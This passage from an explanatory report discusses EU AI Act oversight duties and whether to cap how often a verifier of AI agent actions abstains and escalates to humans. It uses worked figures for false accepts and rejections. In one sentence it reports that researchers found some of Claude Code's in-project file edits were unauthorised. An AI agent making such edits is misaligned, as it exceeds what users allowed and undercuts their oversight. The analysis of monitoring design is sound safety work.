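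Article 14, as adopted in 2024, sets no numerical limit on escalations. Article 13 requires providers' instructions to include accuracy figures and a description of oversight measures, but it does not specifically mention abstention rates. Technical standards or industry-specific rules could add more detailed requirements.

Escalating cases to people does not exempt a provider from these duties. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the delay allows time to prepare the standards and other support organizations need to comply.

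### The case against a cap

A cap on abstention can force a verifier to decide cases that it should leave to someone else. If C may reject at most 100 safe actions, lowering its abstention limit from 1,300 to 300 raises its false accepts from 10 to 40. Under the higher limit, people would review 1,000 more actions and have a chance to catch the 30 additional unsafe ones.

A fixed cap is most dangerous when conditions change. Suppose a software update introduces unfamiliar commands, and the number of actions scoring 3 doubles to 2,000, with 3% still unsafe. If C can escalate only 1,300 actions, it must accept or reject about 1,000 of the 3s itself. Accepting them would let through about 30 more unsafe actions, and rejecting them would block about 970 safe ones. It may be better to pause the agent when the reviewers reach their limit, so that C is not forced to give a verdict.

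Defenders of a cap can reply that reviewers have limited time, so unlimited escalation only postpones the forced decision. They can add that a verifier may be able to abstain less without guessing more. Part of the abstention in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* comes from confidence scores that rank outputs poorly, so a better score could reduce it. But when the researcher combined several existing scores, the ranking improved only slightly and no additional systems met their targets. New information can help more, as access to files and databases did for VeriCUA.

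Requiring verdicts on fewer kinds of action also reduces abstention. Claude Code exempts file edits inside the project because users can review them in the project's version history, but Ji and colleagues found that some of those edits were unauthorised. Restricting what the agent may do avoids that problem but makes the agent less useful.

If the agent in the running example could neither run scripts nor change remote systems, B would have 7,500 actions to judge, 60 of them unsafe. Its abstentions would fall from 8,400 to about 5,950, which is 79% of the remaining actions. B would still need a better way to tell safe actions from unsafe ones.
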